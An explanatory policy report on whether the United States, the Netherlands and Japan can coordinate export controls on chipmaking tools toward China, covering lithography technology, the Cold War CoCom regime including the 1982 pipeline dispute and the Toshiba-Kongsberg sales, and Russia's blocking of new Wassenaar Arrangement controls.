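# Can the countries that make chipmaking tools agree on export controls toward China?

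## What are chipmaking tools, and how do states control their export?

Chipmaking tools, which official texts call "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", are the machines that factories use to make semiconductors. Most of them come from companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and China is one of the largest buyers. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of its most advanced tools to China. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with the United States to impose limits of their own, but the three countries have no treaty and no permanent body to coordinate their rules. Whether they could agree on a more lasting arrangement depends partly on technology, since each country makes machines that the other two do not, and partly on how export-control law works.

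Worldwide sales of chipmaking tools reached $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The Dutch company ASML led with $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and KLA, also American. In *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026*, Yole Group expects sales of wafer-processing machines alone to rise from $129 billion in 2025 to about $162 billion in 2026. American companies hold 47 percent of the equipment market and European companies 18 percent, according to Boston Consulting Group figures cited in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025).

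### The steps of making a chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an introduction on ASML's website, describes the steps that follow. A deposition tool lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the blueprint of one layer, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. In the common type of resist, the parts struck by light dissolve and leave open channels. An etching tool then carves the pattern into the material underneath. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to tune how well it conducts. Polishing tools flatten the surface for the next layer, and inspection tools look for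 defects and measure whether the layers line up. The wafer goes through this cycle many times, and the whole process takes thousands of steps and can last more than three months.

No country leads in every step. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calculated national shares for 2024 from the revenue that toolmakers report to TechInsights. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) gives one analyst's estimate for inspection and measurement in 2025.

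| Tool | Task | Market shares | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | ASML, Nikon |
| Deposition | Lays down thin films | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | Applied Materials, Lam Research |
| Dry etching | Carves the pattern with gases | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Polishing | Flattens the wafer between layers | US 60% | Applied Materials |
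| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and misalignment | KLA alone 73.8% | KLA |

Revenue shares lag behind innovation, and CSET warns against using them to measure what a company can build. They also hide dominance in narrower categories. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* breaks the categories down further, using data from about 2021. Two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96 percent of the machines that coat wafers with resist for advanced lithography. Applied Materials and Lam Research made all of the electrochemical coating tools. A factory needs every one of these types of machine, so a country with a monopoly on one type can stop a production line on its own. Where companies from two countries compete, as in etching, a buyer refused by one can turn to the other.

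### EUV, immersion DUV and multi-patterning

Lithography gets the most attention in export policy because it determines how small the features of a chip can be. The limit follows from a formula known as Rayleigh's criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k₁ is a factor that reflects the difficulty of the printing process, with a theoretical minimum of 0.25. A toolmaker can therefore print finer features by using shorter wavelengths of light or larger optics.

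Immersion DUV lithography uses deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With these values, the formula gives about 36 nanometres at best. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, put the limit at 38 in SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law*. ASML and Nikon both make immersion machines, though Nikon's share was only 9 percent in Lin's data. The supplier countries only partly restrict sales of these machines to China.

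EUV lithography uses extreme-ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nanometres for the standard machines and 8 for the newest. Only ASML sells them. A standard machine costs roughly $180 million and the newest type about $380 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. No EUV machine has ever gone to China. The older technique remains the workhorse even so. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025 against 48 EUV machines, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses EUV for only a handful of layers in its 3-nanometre chips. (Names such as "3-nanometre" or "7-nanometre" denote a generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry calls a node. They no longer correspond to the size of any one feature.)

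An immersion machine can print finer patterns than a single exposure allows if the factory exposes the same layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning. According to Cadence's *The History of Lithography, Part 2* (2020), one immersion exposure can print parallel lines no closer than one every 80 nanometres. Suppose the design calls for a line every 60. The chipmaker puts the odd-numbered lines on one mask and the even-numbered lines on another, so that the lines on each mask are 120 nanometres apart. The factory exposes and etches the first set, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then exposes and etches the second set in the gaps.

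The weak point is alignment, as SemiWiki explains. If the second mask lands 5 nanometres to one side, the distances between neighbouring lines alternate between 55 and 65 nanometres, and an error of that size does more damage in tighter designs. In practice, two masks therefore reduce the spacing by less than half. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* puts the reduction at 30 percent, which would bring 80 nanometres down to 56.

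Another version of multi-patterning avoids the second alignment. The factory prints temporary ridges, deposits a film along their sides and etches the ridges away, which leaves two thin walls for every ridge. A second round leaves four. The extra steps require deposition and etching tools, so an immersion machine in China is more useful if its owner also has American and Japanese tools of these kinds. A Dutch limit on lithography therefore leaves part of the problem to the American and Japanese governments.

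Patterning a chip layer with several exposures instead of one takes more time and lowers yield. Semiconductor Engineering reported that ASML, which was then still trying to bring EUV into mass production, counted 34 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip with immersion machines and nine with EUV. Each added step takes machine time and could spoil the wafer. If every step ruined one chip in a hundred (an invented rate, for illustration), about 91 chips in a hundred would survive nine steps and 71 would survive 34. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judges that the technique reduces yields dramatically in Chinese factories and makes production slower and costlier. The same trade-off persists at the leading edge. SemiAnalysis describes a comparison at Intel in which one exposure on ASML's newest EUV machine replaced three exposures on the standard EUV machine and more than 40 process steps.

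### Why the tools matter for AI

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, need densely packed logic chips, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes ASML's EUV machines as a particularly clear chokepoint in their supply. China can partly work around this chokepoint with older DUV machines, which Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect to print millions of chips for Huawei's accelerators in 2026. A shipment of accelerators adds a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a factory equipped with chipmaking tools can produce chips for years, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter limits on tools than on chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if few countries can make advanced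 chips, governments that later wanted to restrain AI development would have fewer factories to monitor and could trace new chips more easily. Both works assume that governments may need to restrain AI, but a government could support the same controls just to keep advanced computing from a rival's army.

### How a state controls an export

A government begins with a control list of goods, software and technology, described in enough technical detail for exporters to tell whether a product is covered. Chipmaking tools appear on such lists as dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. Exporters must apply for a licence before shipping a listed item to certain destinations. The application names the buyer and the intended use, and the authority grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of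 the Commerce Department, administers these controls.

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that the American rules of October 2022 added a list entry for 11 types of tool used only to make advanced chips. The rules set the threshold for logic chips at the 16-nanometre node, with separate thresholds for two kinds of memory chip. The control is countrywide, so an American company needs a licence to sell any of the 11 types to any buyer in China.

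Many other tools can make both advanced and older chips, and for these the rules depended on which factory would use them. In 2022, SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, had some plants that made 14-nanometre chips and others that made 28- or 55-nanometre chips. The 28-nanometre plants could keep buying general-purpose American tools, but selling the same tools to the 14-nanometre plants required a licence, which the exporter could expect the Commerce Department to refuse.

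A government can also restrict exports to particular companies or factories, whatever the general rule for their country. This is called an end-user control. The United States does this through the Entity List, a public register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US jurisdiction. Under the foreign direct product rule, that jurisdiction can extend to goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2022 the Commerce Department added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, to the list.

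Finally, most systems contain a catch-all clause for items that appear on no list. Exporters need a licence for such items if they know, or the authorities have told them, that the goods will be used for a purpose the law forbids. Governments wrote these clauses mainly with weapons of mass destruction in mind, which still limits how they can use them. CSIS notes that many export-control powers, in the United States and elsewhere, can be used only to counter such weapons, so the United States went to great lengths in its October 2022 rules to connect China's chip industry with its nuclear and missile programmes.

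Countrywide controls are blunt but easy to apply, because the exporter has to check only the destination. Controls that depend on the user or the use allow harmless trade, but they require someone to know what a factory really makes, and a restricted company can evade them by buying through an affiliate or moving a machine after delivery. Either kind can cover more than machines. The American rules also cover components and expert advice, and a government can restrict servicing, which includes the maintenance, repair, spare parts and software updates that keep installed tools running.

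When a sale needs a licence, the authority can judge the application in different ways. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is a special reason to agree, which CSIS calls a ban in practice. Under case-by-case review, the outcome is open. The October 2022 rules used both for the same machines. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while factories in China owned by companies from trusted countries received case-by-case review. The Commerce Department soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep buying. How a partner judges applications is the hardest part of its controls for allies to observe. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government might move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change.

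### Why states coordinate their controls

Each country sets its own control lists, licences and review policies, so common controls require governments to align them. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, distinguishes two forms of coordination. A multilateral regime has many, diverse members, and any state may apply if it accepts published criteria. A plurilateral regime is restricted to a small group of countries, generally with closely related security and economic interests. CoCom, the Western body that coordinated controls against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, was plurilateral in this sense, although its full name included the word "multilateral". Plurilateral coordination does not require an institution; governments can agree on parallel measures for a particular purpose,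 as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023.

One of Casey's two reasons for states to coordinate export controls is that coordination makes the controls more effective. A control meant to keep a product from a country achieves less if the country can buy the product elsewhere, or if a third country re-exports it, though the control may still raise the price by reducing supply. CSIS estimated in 2023 that China would probably need decades to replace American chipmaking tools by itself, but that with Dutch or Japanese help its factories could be running again in as little as a year or two. The estimate of decades looks long now that Chinese companies have gained ground in etching and deposition. But the difference between the two estimates still explains why Washington sought a promise against backfilling, in which one supplier takes the sales that another has given up because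 of export controls.

The other reason is cost and fairness to a country's own exporters. A company that must refuse an order loses the revenue, and a foreign competitor under looser rules may win the order and spend the revenue on better products. Customers may also see the restricted company as unreliable and develop substitutes. In 2007 the US Defense Department found that strict controls had hurt the American space industry in this way by encouraging other countries, many of them allies, to build their own, although some analysts dispute the finding. Casey notes that few empirical studies measure the overall economic effect of export controls. A 2000 survey of older work gave only a wide range for the direct losses, from 0.007 to 0.2 percent of US output.

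Casey wrote for American legislators, but the argument from cost is different for the Dutch and Japanese governments. Coordination limits the damage to companies in the country that has already imposed a control. A country that joins later takes on a new cost, because its toolmakers must turn down orders that the first country's control redirected to them.

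## How did Western allies agree on export controls in the Cold War?

The European governments that joined American export controls after the Second World War gave up sales of their own, as the Dutch and Japanese governments do now. They coordinated through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris from January 1950 to March 1994. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, but its members withheld a long list of goods from the Soviet bloc and from China, though how strictly they treated China varied over time.

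### How CoCom worked

Britain and France did much of the work to set up the allies' export controls. By 1949 both governments worried about trade with the Soviet Union, which was developing an atomic bomb, and they negotiated with other Europeans over a list of goods to withhold. According to Casey, American officials preferred this arrangement because they thought a negotiation led by Europeans was more likely to succeed.

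The United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg were the first members. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the same products but were neutral and stayed out. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), described the two countries' cooperation as informal and somewhat unpredictable.

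The Office doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Each government wrote the agreed controls into its own law. The US government kept CoCom's existence secret until 1953, when it disclosed the committee to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were doing too little. CoCom never published its lists, so researchers had to reconstruct them by comparing the members' national lists. Secrecy protected governments whose voters might have objected. In Italy, where the Communist Party won almost a third of the vote, officials were reluctant even to admit membership. Secrecy also let a government deny taking part if the Soviet Union threatened to retaliate.

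The allies kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials, and dual-use industrial goods such as computers and jet engines. Most arguments were about the industrial list. Members embargoed some of the goods on it, sold others only in limited quantities, and could sell the rest as long as they monitored the buyer and reported the sale.

The members reviewed the lists every few years, and any change or exception needed the consent of all. A government whose company wanted to sell an embargoed item brought the request to a weekly meeting in Paris, where a single objection could stop the sale. Governments could override a refusal by declaring a national interest, but an American official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years. More often, a government with a difficult case settled it privately with its allies instead of bringing it to the committee.

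CoCom rarely rejected requests. In 1977 it handled 1,087 and rejected 31, with the United States objecting in 30 of the 31 cases. The United States also filed 419 of the requests itself, many of them for computers, and the committee rejected none of these.

American decisions on export licenses made the allies suspicious. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, but he reversed his decision after a French company won the contract. European officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that Washington was using security rules to hold up American companies' competitors. The Office found no proof of a commercial motive. It noted that American agencies reviewed each request in such detail that they regularly missed CoCom's deadlines, which was a simpler explanation for many of the delays.

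### Why the allies complied

Governments that block a sale want to know that other countries are not making it instead. In *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that the committee met this need by showing each member what the others would and would not embargo. Members could then judge whether their own losses served a purpose. But this information helped only governments that already wanted some controls, and historians disagree about why they wanted them.

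The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the allies' agreement mostly to American aid. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. That trade did not exceed US aid until 1955. Congress tried to use Western Europe's dependence on aid in the Battle Act of 1951, which provided for ending military, economic and financial aid to countries that shipped restricted goods to the Soviet bloc.

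No president ever cut off aid under the act. The law allowed a president to continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, and CoCom's approval of an exception gave him a reason to do so. The threat of losing aid may still have had some effect, because the State Department had to report each such case to Congress, including the country, the product and its value. Access to markets also mattered. When exporters challenged Japan's CoCom controls in court in 1969, the Japanese government argued that breaking with the committee could lead to economic retaliation by the United States and other allies.

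Mastanduno doubts that coercion explains much. In an earlier article, *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), he uses declassified documents to reconstruct the debate in Washington. In early 1950, officials at the Commerce and Defense Departments were frustrated with the allies and suggested coercing them if high-level talks failed. The State Department opposed this, and its view prevailed. After the Korean War broke out in June, European governments became more afraid of a Soviet attack and more willing to accept a broad embargo.

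The Office of Technology Assessment collected figures that fit Mastanduno's account better than its own. The counts of embargoed items are estimates that two scholars compiled from national lists and interviews.

| Year | US aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Items under embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 86 (November) |
| 1951 | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion | 270 (November) |
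| 1954 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 170 (August) |

Between 1949 and 1951, American aid fell by more than half while the embargo list tripled. Aid was almost the same in 1954 as in 1951, but by then the fighting in Korea had stopped and the members had removed 100 items from the list. The length of the list therefore tracked the threat of war more closely than it tracked aid. Aid could still have mattered, since a government that depends on a patron may cooperate without being threatened.

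The purpose of a control also affected whether the allies accepted it. Mastanduno separates three policies. Economic warfare aims to weaken the adversary's whole economy, a strategic embargo withholds only goods of military value, and tactical linkage tightens or loosens trade in response to particular events, such as an invasion. American officials often wanted economic warfare and were more willing than the Europeans to use linkage. The allies accepted economic warfare only for a few years around the Korean War. In 1954, with Britain pressing for cuts, CoCom reduced its three industrial lists from 474 items to 252. In return, the United States got the other members to agree to enforce the remaining controls better. For most of the next four decades, the allies supported a strategic embargo, although they argued constantly about its limits.

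Washington tested those limits in 1962, when it tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It expected Britain to block the embargo in CoCom, so it went to NATO instead. West Germany gave in and made its companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan allowed sales of similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

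### The pipeline dispute of 1982

Twenty years later the United States tried again, this time claiming legal authority over European companies. The Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry natural gas from Siberia to Western Europe. Western European governments wanted the gas to reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and they wanted the equipment orders for industries in recession. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the gas revenue on Western technology.

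Poland's Communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. Reagan blamed Moscow and, at the end of the month, banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban blocked rotors that General Electric was to supply for the pipeline's compressors, the machines that push gas along the pipe. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, held a licence to make the same rotors. To close this gap, Reagan extended the ban on 18 June 1982 to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American licences.

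CoCom had not agreed to any of this. When the French government approved control systems for the pipeline in December 1981, it said it would not refer the sale to the committee, because the goods were not strategic. The European Community formally protested the June order in *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R.*, which called the American claim unlawful under international law.

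The French and British governments then ordered their companies to disobey Washington. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) gives a dated record of the dispute. France told its companies on 22 July to deliver on schedule. In early August Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade to order four companies to honour their contracts. When the American company Dresser Industries told its French subsidiary to stop work on compressors for the pipeline, the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services under a 1959 law. Three finished compressors left Le Havre by ship in late August. Margaret Thatcher said in Glasgow, "We want to deliver, we shall deliver," according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive.

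The Dutch company Sensor Nederland, which had an American parent, also faced conflicting demands. It had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that pick up vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, it then refused to deliver because of the American embargo. A court in The Hague rejected this excuse in September and ordered the company to deliver.

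Washington penalized the two French companies by cutting them off from all American goods, services and technology. A few days later, four senior officials, including the Secretary of State, advised Reagan to soften the penalties. From September the administration barred offending companies only from American oil and gas equipment and technology. It applied this narrower penalty to Nuovo Pignone of Italy, John Brown of Britain and several West German companies, in each case after deliveries had begun. A Dresser executive said even the original penalty would not affect the pipeline order.

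On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions. In his address, published by the Reagan Library (1982), he announced that the allies had agreed to strengthen controls on strategic goods, coordinate their export credit, and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. The existing pipeline contracts went ahead. *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that France dissociated itself from the agreement.

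The Secretary of State, George Shultz, thought the talks had gone well. According to minutes of a White House meeting four days earlier, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, he explained that the allies had been careful not to discuss the pipeline sanctions, so they could feel that they were not negotiating under duress. On this account, the United States got the allies' promises on strategic goods by keeping them separate from its threats.

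The administration had hoped to delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told the Senate in July that the embargo was unlikely to cause a significant delay, because the Soviet Union could combine available European turbines with smaller ones of its own. By September Soviet officials were reporting that a factory in Leningrad had finished the first turbine. The embargo probably failed because it interfered with signed contracts, covered goods the allies did not regard as military, and relied on American authority over companies whose own governments could order them to do the opposite.

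### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

Companies also secretly broke a CoCom rule that every member supported, whereas the pipeline dispute was about a control that governments had never accepted. The rule banned exports to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could cut along three or more independent axes. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the Toshiba Corporation, arranged to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. The machines were two storeys high and could shape ship propellers nine metres across.

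Toshiba Machine falsely told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, two-axis model to improve an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the computer controls and software and gave its own government a matching account. It also signed a five-year service agreement. Four more machines followed under an April 1983 deal, this time disguised as drilling equipment. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that the first group went to Leningrad's Baltic shipyard, where two machines were installed by December 1983, and that the second group was running by late 1984.

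American intelligence learned of the sales in 1986. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, describes how slowly Japan responded. Japan denied the allegations in 1986, rejected them again that December based on information from Toshiba, and denied them once more after the United States presented its evidence to CoCom in January 1987. Norway opened a serious investigation within weeks. Japan admitted the violation only between May and July, after the story reached the American press.

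The violation is not in doubt, but the military damage it caused is uncertain. The Pentagon said the machines had produced smoother propellers, which made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to detect. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. Some officials also had a reason to choose a high number. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines.

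Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. Police arrested several employees, and senior executives resigned at both Toshiba Machine and its parent. C. Itoh, the trading house that had brokered the deal, lost the right to export machine tools to those countries for three months. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In the US, the Reagan administration argued that sanctions would be counterproductive and that it could achieve more by working with allies to improve CoCom. Congress nevertheless included sanctions against the companies in a trade law of August 1988.

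The case exposed a legal weakness that Japan had not fixed since 1969, when a Tokyo court ruled that the trade ministry could not refuse an export on CoCom grounds because the law allowed it to restrict exports only for economic reasons. The ministry kept refusing exports on those grounds, and exporters rarely challenged it. The Nomos Corporation, in a study of Japan's reforms, reports that the government changed the law in 1987 to permit controls for international peace and security. The new law also covered attempted violations, and it raised the longest prison term from three years to five and the longest export ban from one year to three. The ministry increased its export-control staff from 40 to 103, and about 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes. The trade ministry kept control of licensing, and it decided for itself when to consult the foreign ministry, an official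 there told the Christian Science Monitor.

Norway's investigation suggested that the problem was wider. Kongsberg had sold most of its control units to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own machines and re-exported them to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. CoCom could not have caught the false declarations itself because it had no inspectors to check shipments against their licences. It depended on each member's officials, and Japan gave its officials better laws and more staff only after a scandal that threatened its largest alliance.

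### Which of CoCom's conditions hold today?

CoCom depended mainly on a shared fear of the Soviet Union. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, many allies saw the committee as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. The members closed it in 1994 and two years later joined Russia and others in the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. A common threat can still produce fast coordination. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and 37 other countries committed to similar export controls on Russia and Belarus. No comparable shock has united the toolmaking countries against China.

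The amount of trade at stake has changed even more. Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $2.5 billion in 1955. Official EU statistics put trade in goods between the EU and China at about €730 billion in 2024. After adjusting for a roughly twelvefold rise in prices, the second figure is more than 25 times the first. The two groups of countries differ, and East-West trade grew considerably after 1955, but it never came close to today's trade with China, partly because the Soviet bloc produced little that the West wanted and so could not pay for many imports. Executives told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 that this would limit sales of technology even if CoCom disappeared. China can pay for its imports, and its chipmakers are among the best customers for the machines that Washington wants to restrict.

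Washington has also lost the kind of leverage that the Battle Act was meant to use, because the Netherlands and Japan no longer need American aid to rebuild their economies. Both still rely on the United States for defence and sell to its market, and their toolmakers use American components. Washington can use these ties to apply pressure, but the pipeline dispute shows the risk of doing so when an ally's government rejects the purpose of the control.

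Supply is the one condition that is clearly more favourable now than in the Cold War. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told the Office that no Western country had a monopoly on any technology, so if they refused a sale, the Soviet Union would buy the equivalent elsewhere. This is not true today of EUV lithography machines, which only ASML sells, or of several other kinds of chipmaking tool. CoCom needed the consent of 15 or more governments and the goodwill of neutral countries. Three governments could now control many of the most advanced tools, although Chinese toolmakers are narrowing that range.

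CoCom's members met every week and could see and veto each other's exceptional sales. The three governments have no equivalent arrangement today, and none can routinely check whether another has approved a sale that it refused. They have also lost most of the protection that secrecy gave CoCom's members, because each government publishes its control list, so Beijing can see which one to blame for a restriction.

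## Why can the Wassenaar Arrangement not agree on new chip controls?

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed CoCom in 1996, has a common list of dual-use goods to control. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan are members, but so is Russia, and the list changes only if every member agrees. Since 2022 Russia has blocked proposals for new entries, and the members that wanted controls on more chipmaking tools have adopted them separately.

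### How the arrangement differs from CoCom

CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. The new regime included Russia instead of opposing it. It now has 42 members, including most of Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea, but also India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), names no adversary. The Arrangement's purposes are to promote transparency and responsibility in the trade in arms and dual-use goods, and to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of them. Any state may apply if it produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, follows non-proliferation rules and enforces effective export controls. According to the Arrangement's website, members decide by consensus.

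China applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s, but its application stalled. In a June 2026 analysis, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, said this was because members doubted China's record on proliferation and China lost interest. As a member, China could have vetoed additions to the control list.

The members' commitments are political, not legal. They agree on two lists, one for weapons and one for dual-use goods, and each government then requires licences for the listed items under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement calls the decision to grant or refuse a licence the "sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members inform each other when they refuse certain licences, but another member may still approve a similar sale.

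A single member's objection could stop an export under CoCom, but under Wassenaar it can only keep an item off the control list. The Netherlands can therefore refuse to sell a machine to China even if Russia objects, and the United States cannot use the arrangement to make it refuse.

### How an item reaches the list

A change to the list begins as a technical proposal, which working groups discuss during the year. A plenary meeting of all members, usually held in Vienna in December, then accepts or rejects it. The regime then publishes a new list, and governments write the changes into national law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. In 2026, the Netherlands chairs the Experts Group and South Korea chairs the plenary.

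A proposal has to define the item to be controlled by measurable properties, such as the wavelength of a machine's light or the temperature at which a chamber operates. Small changes in these numbers can decide whether a company's best-selling product is on the list, so members have commercial as well as technical reasons to argue about them.

Adding a technology to Wassenaar's control lists can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (November 2024). Putting the change into national law adds a further delay. The US Bureau of Industry and Security put some of the December 2018 plenary's decisions into force in May 2019 but did not issue its rule for the rest until 2020. The EU adopted the changes that members agreed in December 2025 in November 2026.

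### Which chipmaking tools the list covers

The EU copies Wassenaar's entries into its own list of dual-use goods, so the EU list shows what the members have agreed. In the version published as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the main entry for chipmaking tools carries the number 3B001. It covers a lithography machine for wafers if the machine meets either of two conditions:

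- its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres; or
- it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to a set formula.

EUV machines meet the first condition because their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, well below 193. Immersion DUV machines do not, because their wavelength is exactly 193. The second condition uses Rayleigh's criterion to calculate the smallest feature a machine can print, with K, the factor for the difficulty of the process, set at 0.35. For an immersion machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the result is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, which is above the limit of 45, so the machine is not on the list. In practice, such machines can print finer features than that, and they are the lithography machines that matter most to Chinese chipmakers, who cannot buy EUV.

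The list also covers several products that support EUV, including blank masks, light-sensitive resists and software for designing mask patterns. The other tools it covers include some ion implanters and some equipment that grows crystalline layers of materials other than silicon. It has no entry for dry etching and very little on deposition, the two fields that American companies lead.

The EUV entry also shows that Wassenaar leaves licensing decisions to each government. Members agree that a company should need a licence to export an EUV machine, but the entry does not require the Dutch government to refuse a licence for China. If the Netherlands had approved a sale, no other member could have vetoed it under Wassenaar's rules.

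### How Russia has blocked additions

The Wassenaar Arrangement does not publish a record of vetoes. After each plenary, the chair issues a statement listing what members agreed, and the statements for 2024 and 2025 mention no rejected proposals. The evidence that Russia has vetoed proposals comes from other governments and specialists who follow the regime.

The European Commission, which maintains the EU list, has become more direct about blaming Russia. In a January 2024 White Paper, it referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. In its explanatory memorandum for the September 2025 list update, it wrote that the regimes had made few changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia" after its attack on Ukraine. SIPRI writes that Russia has vetoed new entries in all three control regimes it belongs to, which are Wassenaar and the regimes for missiles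 and nuclear goods.

The Commission had a reason to favor this account, because the deadlock justified a larger role for the EU in export controls. But *Technical Proposals*, an annex on a Latvian government portal, supports the claim that members had prepared controls on chipmaking tools for Wassenaar. It sets out new controls in Wassenaar's numbering system, covering lithography, deposition and EUV masks, among other things. The EU later adopted many of them almost word for word. The annex shows that the drafting was finished, but not which member objected.

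Russia also has a clear motive to block new controls. CSIS reports that Russia wants to ensure that the arrangement "is not directed against it" and to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. EU sanctions ban the export of anything on the EU's dual-use list to Russia, so Russia loses legal access to another European product whenever it agrees to a new Wassenaar entry and the EU copies it.

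Even so, Russia has not blocked every new control. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), members agreed on new controls for sub-orbital spacecraft and for technology that produces metal powders for 3D printing. On semiconductors, they only clarified an existing entry for coated substrates, the base layers manufacturers build chips on.

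The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members revised control list entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement does not mention chipmaking tools. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

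### Would the members agree without Russia?

Russia may not be the only obstacle. Negotiations were slow before 2022, and SIPRI notes that additions to the control lists often take a long time even when no member uses its veto. The members also disagree about China. CSIS reports that European governments are wary of controls that explicitly target China, because these could provoke Beijing and threaten trade and investment.

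Past plenaries don't show whether Wassenaar members could agree on broad controls on chipmaking tools for China if relations with Russia were normal. The United States introduced its own such controls in October 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, so no plenary has considered controls of this kind under normal relations.

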